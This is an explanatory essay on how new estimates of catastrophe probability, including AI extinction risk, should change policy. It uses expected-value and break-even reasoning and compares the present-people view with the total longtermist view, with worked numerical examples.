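# Longtermist values, small probabilities of catastrophe, and when new research should change policy

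## Expected value, existential catastrophe and longtermism

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are commonly cited as possible causes. Philosophers and policy researchers disagree about how much new findings about the probability of such an event should change government policy.

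Suppose one study lowers the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction this century from 2% to 1%, and another does the same for the chance that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people) swing the next national election. After the deepfake study, an electoral authority that was about to buy an expensive detection system might reasonably cancel the order. Yet some people hold that the extinction study should change almost nothing, because a loss that large justifies strong precautions at 1% just as it did at 2%. Both estimates fall by the same amount, so the difference in response must come from the size of the loss or from what anyone can do about the risk.

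### Probability without a track record

Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no such record for human extinction, or even for much milder disasters. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that no event has ever killed 5 billion people, so no long-run frequency exists for one. A probability in such a case expresses a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is, given their evidence, that the event will happen. Someone who gives humanity a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century treats it, for betting and planning, as being as likely as rolling a particular number on a die.

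Degrees of belief should still be based on evidence. Shulman and Thornley list near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models that extrapolate to very large disasters, and trends such as the growth of AI capabilities. Sometimes the evidence is very good, as it is for asteroids. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who estimated many such risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020), discusses them in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Astronomers put the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million for an average century. For the coming century the figure is roughly a hundred times lower, because they have plotted the paths of the ones they know about and none is due to hit. But it still takes judgement to estimate whether an impact would kill everyone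 and whether people could stockpile enough food to survive it.

Estimates of most of the other risks rest almost entirely on judgement. Ord calls his figures subjective estimates, meant to convey an order of magnitude, and says readers need not accept them. He puts the total existential risk for the century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Because these figures are meant to be right only to an order of magnitude, a study could halve one of them without contradicting it.

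### Expected value

To compare options whose results are uncertain, decision theorists multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. The total is the option's expected value. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a convenient example in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). Suppose a government can lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain, or else take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people then alive. Suppose also that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Measured in deaths averted, the options come to:

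- poverty: 1 billion × 0.1 = 100 million
- war: 10 billion × 0.01 = 100 million

The result is a tie, so if a study halved the 1%, the poverty programme would have the higher expected value. Expected value is an average over the ways things might go, and it can differ greatly from what actually happens. In 99 cases out of 100, the attempt to prevent the war achieves nothing. Alexander doubts that anyone ever faces this choice, and he admits that he included the certain rescue of a billion people to make the two options equal.

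### Existential and global catastrophes

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition is important because extinction alone is too narrow a category. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives examples in which people survive: a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns; a totalitarian regime uses new technology to control the whole world permanently; or climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

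The word "permanently" makes it hard to tell whether an existential catastrophe has happened. A year after a totalitarian takeover, nobody could know whether it would last for ever, and if the regime fell a century later, then on one natural definition no existential catastrophe had taken place. Greaves observes that it still makes sense to speak of the *risk* beforehand, since a takeover with a high chance of lasting counts towards it. Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come well before anyone dies. With an asteroid, that would be the last moment when deflecting it or storing food could still have worked.

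A global catastrophe is not necessarily an existential one. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Today, 5 billion deaths would leave around 3 billion people alive. If humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia, the event was not existential, however terrible it was. An existential catastrophe can also fall short of 5 billion deaths. For example, a permanent world dictatorship might kill far fewer people.

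By Ord's estimates, a full-scale nuclear war is much more likely than an existential catastrophe caused by one. He puts the chance of such a war over the next century at about 5%, and the chance that it would end humanity's potential, if it happened, at about 2%. Multiplied together, these give a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. The 5% depends on geopolitics, and the 2% mainly on nuclear winter, the cooling and darkening that would follow if soot from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had lowered his estimate of the existential risk, partly because the scientists who now work on nuclear winter do not suggest that it would cause extinction. Places like New Zealand could fish and would probably keep an industrial society going. He still allows some probability for effects that nobody has modelled, because the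 nuclear age was 38 years old before anyone proposed nuclear winter. New research on soot would therefore affect the 2% but not the 5%, while a collapse in arms control would mainly affect the 5%, unless arsenals also grew, which would affect the 2% as well.

The 5% figure is uncertain. Shulman and Thornley give about 3% and describe Ord's figure as roughly in line with other published estimates. One of those is Luisa Rodriguez's aggregate of forecasts by experts and others with strong forecasting records. It puts the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year, which compounds to about 32% over a century if it stays constant. Part of the gap may be due to wars that stop well short of full scale, but "roughly in line" is a loose description of estimates this far apart.

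Which kind of catastrophe one counts also decides which findings look important. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, treat them as independent, and get a chance of about 17% that at least one happens this century:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

The AI and pandemic figures in that sum are Ord's estimates of existential risk, while the nuclear figure is his estimate of the chance of full-scale war, which is assumed to kill at least 5 billion people. If a study halved the estimated chance of such a war, the total would fall from about 17% to about 15%. If the formula instead used Ord's existential figure for nuclear war (0.1%), the total would start near 13%, and halving that figure would lower it by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. The study would therefore be excellent news for someone who wants to avoid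 5 billion deaths, but would barely change the risk for someone who cares only about existential catastrophe.

### Longtermism, and the other reason to fear extinction

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, a definition similar to the one in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, explain that its defenders usually start from the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend a stronger version, which holds that impact on the far future, beginning about a hundred years from now, is the most important feature of what people do today. They argue for it for a few large decisions, chiefly how a society or a donor spends money and how a person chooses a career, and do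 not need it to hold for every choice.

William MacAskill, replying to Alexander's post, wrote that protecting future generations is *a* key moral priority under ordinary longtermism and *the* key moral priority under strong longtermism. He prefers to promote the ordinary view, partly because he is more confident that it is true.

Neither version is necessary for worrying about extinction. Alexander complained that advocates kept asking people to care about the year 30,000 when the danger they had in mind might kill their listeners. He noted that most biosecurity and nuclear projects aim at the next 10 to 30 years. Shulman and Thornley make the same point with a calculation that doesn't count future generations. If the 17% is spread evenly over the century, the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade is about 1.85%. Such an event would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion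 people, so an average American's chance of dying in one over the decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The weak point is the assumption that the risk is spread evenly. Shulman and Thornley concede that the dangers from AI and pandemics may peak later than this decade, though they expect the world to be better prepared by then.

Alexander thinks the two outlooks seldom recommend different things in practice, but his own example shows how they could. Ending poverty and preventing the war are equally valuable only to someone who counts just the 10 billion people alive at the time. A longtermist also counts all the generations who would never exist if the war happened, which makes preventing it far more valuable even though the 1% is unchanged. MacAskill accepts that the two camps may agree for now but thinks the agreement is fragile. Someone who cares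 only about people now alive might decide that the benefits of advanced AI within their own lifetime are worth a small chance of disaster, and want it built faster.

### What "the risk" can mean

In policy arguments, "the risk" may mean the chance that the catastrophe happens, the amount by which a policy lowers that chance, or the chance that one person's contribution makes the difference. Greaves and MacAskill give figures for AI that show how much these three quantities differ.

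Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century. They regard this as highly conservative, since expert judgement tends to fall between 1% and 10%. They then suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would cut the risk by 1% of its value, which lowers a 0.1% chance by 1 in 100,000. A donor who gives $10,000 provides a hundred-thousandth of the billion, so if the effect is proportional, the gift has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting the catastrophe. (Greaves and MacAskill write $10 billion at this last step, which would make it 1 in 100 billion, but their answer fits the $1 billion they use earlier.) A government told that the risk is 1 in 1,000 and a donor told that a gift has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting it may therefore be getting figures based on the same beliefs.

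A study can change one of these quantities without changing another. If new evidence halves the chance of catastrophe to 0.05%, and the spending still averts 1% of the cases, then the billion dollars reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 200,000. The reduction is the same if the chance stays at 0.1% but the spending turns out to avert only 0.5% of the cases. Only the first finding changes the estimated risk from AI, but both halve the number of lives the plan is expected to save per dollar.

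The chance of catastrophe also depends on policy more than it seems to. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 takes into account the efforts he expects people to make once the dangers become obvious. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate would be about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring those dangers. The lower figure depends on precautions that nobody has yet taken, so a government would be mistaken to cite it as a reason to skip them.

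Estimates that fall over time can mislead in a similar way. In *The Precipice Revisited*, written almost four years after his book came out, Ord judged that the existential risk from climate change had gone down. Emissions were running well below the worst path climate scientists had considered, in part because people had acted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Action to cut emissions had lowered the risk, whereas the narrower range meant that the worst warming had been less likely all along. The difference matters to a government that is thinking of relaxing its climate policy, because only the reduction in risk from lower emissions depends on keeping emissions low.

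## The argument that new findings matter less when the stakes are very large

A precaution's break-even probability, p*, is the level of risk below which the precaution is no longer worth its cost. A government needs to know p* before it relaxes a precaution because the risk has fallen. According to the argument from large stakes, p* is tiny for precautions against existential catastrophe, so the estimated risk could fall a long way without reaching it.

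### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk. If the catastrophe has probability p without the measure, it has probability (1 − f)p with it, so the measure lowers the probability by fp. Let V be the stakes, meaning the size of the loss if the catastrophe happens, in the same units as the cost. The expected benefit is the reduction in probability times the loss, and the measure is worth its cost when

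fpV > C

Dividing both sides by fV gives

p > p*, where p* = C/(fV)

The break-even probability p* is inversely proportional to the loss V, so a loss ten times as large makes p* ten times smaller. A cheaper or more effective measure also has a lower p*. The ratio of the estimated risk p to p* equals the ratio of expected benefit to cost, so a measure whose expected benefit is 80 times its cost would still break even if p fell to an eightieth of its present value.

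C has to include everything that people give up, such as medical advances delayed by a safety rule that slows research. The formula also uses the same f whether the risk is high or low, and it compares the measure only with doing nothing. A government with a limited budget also has to compare it with other measures, because a measure that easily breaks even can still be a worse choice than another.

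### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A government is considering a $10 billion safety programme that would remove 1% of the risk that AI causes human extinction, and it values a life at $1 million. On the present-people view, which counts only the interests of people alive now, extinction would cost 8 billion lives, or $8 quadrillion. The break-even probability is then

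p* = $10 billion / (0.01 × $8 quadrillion) = 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%

The total view adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so preventing future lives counts as a loss. If extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, and each is also valued at $1 million, p* falls to 1 in 10 billion. The people alive today add less than a millionth to that loss.

The expected benefit of the programme at three levels of risk is:

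| Estimated risk | Present-people view | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.6 trillion | $2 quintillion |
| 1% | $800 billion | $1 quintillion |
| 0.005% | $4 billion | $5 quadrillion |

A study that lowers the estimate from 2% to 1% halves the programme's expected benefit, but the benefit still far exceeds the cost on both views. If the study instead lowers the estimate to 0.005%, someone who counts only present people should reject the programme, because it would cost $10 billion for an expected benefit of $4 billion. On the total view, the expected benefit would still be 500,000 times the cost.

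The thresholds are low for this particular programme, but other measures against extinction can have much higher ones. Suppose a plan costs $1 trillion and removes the same 1% of the risk. On the present-people view its p* is 1.25%, so the study that lowers the estimate from 2% to 1% would change the decision. The original $10 billion programme would have the same p* if it removed only 0.01% of the risk, so a study of how well the programme works could also give a reason to stop it.

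### An election law

Now suppose that a law against election misinformation would cost $500 million and remove 10% of the risk that misinformation swings the next national election, an outcome that the legislature values as a $50 billion loss. These figures are also illustrative. They give

p* = $500 million / (0.1 × $50 billion) = 10%

If experts' estimates of the risk range from 1% to 30%, the law might be a waste of money or a good investment. Its expected benefit is $50 million at 1%, a tenth of its cost, and $1.5 billion at 30%, three times its cost. A study that convinced the legislature that the risk was 5% rather than 20% would be a good reason to drop the law.

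The result depends heavily on the chosen figures. If the loss were $500 billion, p* would be 1%, at the bottom of the disputed range, and hardly any finding would count against the law. Even when p* is well inside the range, a finding may not change the verdict. This law is still worth passing if the estimate falls from 30% to 15%, and it is not worth passing at either 2% or 1%. An electoral authority that cancels a deepfake detection system when the estimate falls from 2% to 1% is right to do so only if that system's p* lies between the two figures. So a finding about a near-term harm can determine whether a policy is worthwhile, but often it won't.

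### The argument in six premises

The full argument is a composite of claims by several authors. Writers on existential risk supply most of it, while the claim about elections draws on a separate body of research. It has six premises:

1. The loss from an existential catastrophe is so large that the break-even probability of worthwhile precautions lies far below current estimates of the risk.
2. Small probabilities get their full weight in expected value, however small they are.
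3. A finding matters to policy only if it could change what the policymaker chooses.
4. The precaution lowers the risk and does not raise it.
5. No single finding is likely to push the estimate below the break-even probability.
6. For a measure against election misinformation, the break-even probability lies inside the range of estimates that experts dispute.

If all six claims are true, a new finding about the probability of an existential catastrophe will seldom change which precautions are right, but a new finding about election misinformation may well do so.

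Whether p* lies far below current estimates depends partly on moral values, which determine whose lives count in V, and partly on whose estimates one uses. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with training and strong records in forecasting) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert said 3%, and a quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and the 25th percentile was too close to zero to read off the graph. Both medians are well above the safety programme's threshold of 0.0125% on the present-people view, the superforecasters' by a factor of about 30. Some of the most optimistic forecasters may already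 be below that threshold, but on the total view their estimates would have to be below 1 in 10 billion.

The total view also depends more on giving small probabilities their full weight, which some decision theorists reject. At a 1% risk, the programme lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. If the risk were only 1 in 10 billion, the programme would lower it by 1 in a trillion, and that would still be worth $10 billion on the total view.

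Policymakers rarely face a plain yes or no, so a finding can matter even if it does not change whether a programme goes ahead. After an encouraging study, a government might keep its programme but make it smaller, postpone it or spend the money on a different kind of safety work.

The formula depends on the assumption that f is positive. If the programme instead raised the risk by 1% of its value, perhaps by speeding up AI research, then at a 1% risk the expected loss on the present-people view would be $800 billion, on top of the $10 billion cost. Very large stakes make such a mistake worse, and a finding about the direction of the effect could reverse the policy even if p stayed the same. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development is likely to raise the risk.

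An estimate of 2% would have to be halved eight times to fall below p* on the present-people view, and 28 times on the total view. But evidence can move an estimate by much more than a factor of two. Tracking asteroids led to a hundredfold drop, and a finding about AI that strong would take a 1% estimate to 0.01%, which is low enough to stop the programme on the present-people view.

Evidence like that may be hard to get for AI. Few participants in the forecasting tournament changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts depend mostly on people's prior beliefs, since so little evidence bears on the question. That supports the premise that one more finding won't move the estimate very far, but an estimate may stay the same either because a lot of evidence supports it or because nobody knows what would count as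 evidence against it.

With elections, researchers can compare predictions with what happened. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, call current concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence". *Don't Panic Yet*, an assessment from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, contrasts widespread predictions of AI-driven manipulation with the smaller influence that AI had on national elections. Other factors, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered much more. Such evidence can move an estimate across a threshold of 10%, but it also suggests that the true figure may be near the bottom of the range, where further findings would stop mattering. The harm from a swung election is also hard to quantify, so p* is uncertain too.

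### Who has argued for it

Shulman and Thornley say their estimates of catastrophic risk need not be perfectly accurate, because "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value." They use the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to other policies, and cite a 2004 work by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, as a precedent.

One argument for leaving future generations out of the calculation is that governments following the usual longtermist argument would impose extreme costs on people alive today for minuscule reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. In the worked example, where the risk is 1%, the total view would justify spending up to $1 quintillion to remove 1% of that risk. That is roughly ten thousand times what the whole world produces in a year. Under the present-people view, the limit would be $800 billion. New findings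 are therefore very unlikely to change the policy under the total view, but only because that view justifies spending more than any government could afford. The present-people view gives more believable limits but leaves a smaller margin for error.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives the fullest defence in *X-risk agnosticism*. He argues that society should spend something on reducing the risk of global catastrophe unless it can rule that risk out with extreme confidence, perhaps to below one in a million. He compares this to safety engineering at a nuclear power plant, which he thinks is worth paying for even though he trusts that any given reactor is very unlikely to fail badly in his lifetime. He estimates existential risk for the century at about 1%, and admits that the numbers are basically made up. He can easily imagine an argument persuading him to lower his estimate to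 0.1%, but has trouble imagining one that would convince him there was nothing to worry about.

His reason is that he spreads his confidence over several ways of estimating the risk. Humanity's record of survival is reassuring, for example, while many AI experts are highly concerned. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to a model that puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, and 90% credence to one that puts it at practically zero. Their overall estimate is 1%. If a study then raises their credence in the reassuring model to 99%, their overall estimate falls to 0.1%. That is still eight times the p* of the safety programme on the present-people view. To get below p*, their credence in the alarming model would have to fall below 1 in 800.

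Chappell's one-in-a-million threshold makes sense only for cheap measures, at least if the benefit is to present people. Removing 1% of a one-in-a-million risk is worth $80 million at $1 million a life, far less than the cost of the $10 billion programme. The commitment he asks for is modest. He rejects putting 99.9% of the world's resources into preventing catastrophe, though he thinks that even 0.001% would be imprudently little.

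Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, applies similar reasoning to the size of the future. He argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, no matter how many other credible models imply that little is at stake. In the worked example, someone who gives only 1% credence to a future of 10¹⁶ lives, and ignores every smaller future, should still expect 10¹⁴ lives. That raises p* from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million, which doesn't change whether the programme is worthwhile at any risk estimate that people actually defend. Chappell makes an exception for cases where equally high stakes on the other side cancel these out.

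David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises longtermism, calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He objects that Chappell gives a substantial probability to strong claims about the future without much new evidence. One such claim is the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad points out that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. He imagines one in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols for ever, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the far future must have very low probabilities because they contradict one another.

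He also warns that each use of the gambit lowers the expected value of acting, and that longtermists tend to use it several times. At a 1% risk, the safety programme exceeds the total view's threshold by a factor of 100 million. Four independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being right, would eliminate that margin. On the present-people view the margin is only a factor of 80, but that view needs no assumptions about how many people will live in the distant future.

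In a comment on the post, Chappell replied that people reasonably disagree about what is implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extreme, such as the apparent certainty that nobody will settle other star systems within two thousand years. Chappell is right that neither starting point should be accepted by default, so a figure of 1% needs a defence just as much as a figure of 0.001% does. Without a defence of the figure used, we cannot show that the estimate will stay above p*.

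Some people in online discussions of AI risk make a blunter version of the argument. They say nobody needs to know where between 1% and 99% the chance of an AI catastrophe lies, because even 1% would make AI the most important existential risk and researchers should try every promising safety project anyway. But Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3%, so a 1% risk would put AI second. Different levels of risk also call for different safety projects. Critics reply that if people don't count the far future, 1% and 99% call for very different policies. A 1% risk may justify rules against the worst outcomes but not a long, broad pause in AI development, which would also delay the benefits of AI. At 99%, the pause looks much more attractive. The $1 trillion plan illustrates this on a smaller scale. On the present-people view, an expensive measure can have a p* above 1%, so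 where the risk lies in the range matters a great deal.

More moderate writers claim only that low estimates are enough to justify some safety work. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* puts the chance that AI dooms humanity in the next 15 years at 2.76% and supports efforts to make AI safer. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends forecasts of existential risk, but suggests that they help policymakers more by showing which events might lead to a catastrophe than by giving the exact spread of probabilities. It advises asking how much risk a policymaker will accept. That level is a threshold, like p*, but it need not come from a cost-benefit calculation.

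Some people who reject the argument from large stakes also want policy to depend less on the exact probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the longtermist version to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They accept that even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would have drastic implications if the figure were reliable, but they regard such figures as guesses. They therefore recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and changes that make governments more responsive to new evidence. Reliable estimates of 1% and 0.01% would have different implications for the safety programme, because its present-people threshold of 0.0125% lies between them.

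Another objection is to treating p as fixed. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the speculative assumption that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) will exist comes to constrain every other policy choice. The group would prefer to treat its arrival as one possible outcome that policy can promote or avoid. The formula can include this option, since a decision not to build such systems is also a measure, with a large f and probably a large C. A government that assumes the systems will arrive and considers only safety programmes for them never compares those programmes with not building the systems.

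Research can also be a low priority for reasons unrelated to the size of the stakes. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, extra effort on AI governance now does more good through advocacy than through research, because policymakers are not acting on what researchers already know. If so, even a study that moved an estimate across p* might change very little until somebody persuaded a government to act on it.

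## How moral values set the size of the stakes

In the worked example, the $10 billion programme breaks even at a risk of 1 in 8,000 if only people alive now count, and at 1 in 10 billion if future people count too. The first premise of the argument from large stakes is that thresholds like these are far below current risk estimates. Whether that is true depends on V, the size of the loss. Published figures for the number of lives at stake differ by more than 40 powers of ten.

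### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to transport and pollution, starting from their estimate of a 1.85% chance that a global catastrophe will kill at least five-ninths of the world's population in the next decade.

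Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures to lower that risk, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, arms control and research on AI safety. The items add up to about $320 billion over ten years, nearly all of it for pandemics, and they allow $400 billion. They expect the package to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, preventing a catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000 worlds like ours. They think this is a low bar, though they admit they lack the space to defend it fully.

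To price the benefit, agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own chance of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, the group would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and the bottom of its range was about $7 million. With the lower figure, the calculation runs:

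- cut in each American's risk of death: 5/9 × 0.1% ≈ 0.055%
- lives saved: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500
- value: 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

Agencies also discount benefits that arrive later. If the government pays the whole cost at once and the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so on the present-people view the package is worth about $517 billion, against a cost of $400 billion.

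Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be cautious. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, and they also calculate the benefit using a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The table compares the two sets of figures, with the 80% share applied to both. The last row is based on the assumption that the package removes the same fraction of the risk however high the risk is.

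| | Cautious figures | Less cautious figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Benefit to all Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit to Americans alive now | $517 billion | $6.4 trillion |
| That benefit divided by the cost | 1.3 | 16 |
| Break-even risk per decade | 1.4% | 0.11% |

With the less cautious figures, the estimate of 1.85% could fall by a factor of 16 before the package stopped being worthwhile, but with the cautious ones, a study that halved the estimate would be enough to reject the package. The present-people view can therefore give a low p*, but not for everything a government might buy. The columns differ most in how well the package is assumed to work, which no study of the risk itself would settle.

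All these calculations leave out foreigners. A US government that valued only its own citizens, at $11.8 million each, would put the loss from extinction at $3.9 quadrillion before discounting, about half the figure in the worked example. The $10 billion programme would break even at a risk of about 0.026%, well below the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI.

The case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on estimates of anything unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year, so the measures would have to cut the risk by a fifth. Their p* on those figures is just under 1%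 a year. The estimated risk is barely above that, but it is based on how often such pandemics have happened.

### Counting everyone who might live

On the total view, V also includes the people who will never exist if humanity dies out. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) collects several estimates of how many there might be. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined 1 billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives if each lasts 100 years. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives.

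Greaves and MacAskill use a lower figure, 10¹⁴ expected lives, for a future spent entirely on Earth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper explains that a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years, with 10 billion lives a century, is enough to reach that figure. Their main estimate, which allows for larger futures, is 10²⁴. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates about 10³⁰, mostly digital people in scenarios where humanity spreads to other planets and stars. His estimate is about 10²⁸ even when he is extremely pessimistic about such expansion. The largest figure in common use, 10⁵², assumes that humanity settles space. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* attributes it to Bostrom.

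At $1 million a life, these numbers give the $10 billion programme the following thresholds:

| Estimate | Future lives | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 100 million |
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main estimate | 10²⁴ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Newberry | 10³⁰ | 1 in 10²⁴ |
| Bostrom, with space settlement | 10⁵² | 1 in 10⁴⁶ |

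The rows give different kinds of estimate. Bostrom's figures are for the number of people who could live if things went well, whereas Greaves and MacAskill's Earth-only figure allows for a 99.9% chance that humanity does not last a billion years. But the choice of row hardly matters for this programme. No forecaster could claim to know that the risk from AI is below 1 in 100 million, so the first premise seems to hold on any of these estimates.

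### When the danger returns every century

Those thresholds treat the size of the loss as independent of the risk. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the two are connected, because if humanity survives this century, it still has to survive the next one. If every century is dangerous, humanity probably has a short future, and a catastrophe now would destroy less.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, has three assumptions. Each century of human life has the same value v, each century carries the same risk r of existential catastrophe, and every such catastrophe is an extinction. Let W be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, and if it does, it gains v and faces the same prospects again:

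W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r

Surviving this century is therefore worth v + W, which equals v/r. That is only five centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20%, but a thousand centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

A measure that lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount d raises the chance of survival by d, so it is worth dv/r. A measure that removes a proportion f of the risk lowers it by d = fr, so it is worth fv. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%, but halving the risk is worth 0.5v in both cases.

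Authors in this debate use both absolute and proportional cuts, often without saying which. Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-point cut is absolute, and Thorstad points out that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point must be too. The $10 billion programme and the $1 billion of spending that Greaves and MacAskill imagine each remove a proportion of the risk. *High risk, low reward* starts with proportional cuts and brings in absolute ones to answer the objection that it is unfair to compare halving a 20% risk with halving a 2% risk, since the first is probably harder. Thorstad replies that absolute cuts only make things worse for people who think the risk is high, because a one-point cut loses half its value if a study doubles the estimate of r from 10% to 20%.

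For proportional cuts, the stakes are v/r, so p* = Cr/(fv). A study that doubles r also doubles p*, so the programme looks exactly as good as before. Findings about the level of risk would then make no difference to policy. This is a stronger conclusion than the argument from large stakes reaches, even though the stakes here are far from astronomical.

Suppose that 10 billion people live in each century. Removing 1% of the risk is then worth 100 million lives, so the $10 billion programme costs $100 per life saved. Thorstad cites an estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000. The programme looks much better than bed nets whether r is 20% or 0.2%. A finding about f, however, could reverse the comparison. If the programme removed only 0.01% of the risk, it would cost $10,000 per life saved, and bed nets would look better at any level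 of r.

These results hold only if a study changes the estimated risk for every century equally. Evidence that this century is unusually dangerous does not shorten the future beyond it, so v/r stays the same while the chance of losing that value goes up. This makes a proportional cut in risk more valuable.

The model also assumes that later centuries are no better than this one, but Thorstad relaxes this by letting value grow. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, removing a proportion f of this century's risk is worth fv/r. If it grows quadratically, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much, the same reduction is worth fv(2 − r)/r². At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is then worth 0.5v under linear growth and 4.5v under quadratic growth. At a risk of 0.2%, it is worth 50v and nearly 50,000v. Growth makes prevention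 more valuable at every level of risk, but it helps optimists far more than pessimists. Even permanent measures have limited value for pessimists. If every century has the same value and the risk is 20%, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century is worth only about 0.56v, and removing nine-tenths is worth 45v.

### A time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis holds that today's high risk will fall permanently if humanity survives the next few centuries. It changes the result more than any of the growth assumptions above. Thorstad traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

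Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a much lower level q. A cut of d in this century's risk pays off in full only if humanity also survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. After that, the safe future is worth about v/q. Most of the value of the cut is therefore

d × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v/q

If r is 20% and the risk falls to 0.01% right after this century, a one-percentage-point cut in this century's risk is worth about 100v, compared with 0.05v if the risk never falls. Even a 1% credence in such a fall adds 1v to the value of the cut, twenty times what the constant-risk model contributes. If a study lowered that credence to 0.1%, the total would drop from about 1.05v to 0.15v. A finding about whether the risk will fall can therefore matter more than one about how large it is today.

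The next table uses Thorstad's full formula to value a one-point cut at r = 20%.

| Dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0v | 10v | 100v |
| 2 | 0.8v | 8v | 80v |
| 5 | 0.4v | 4.1v | 41v |
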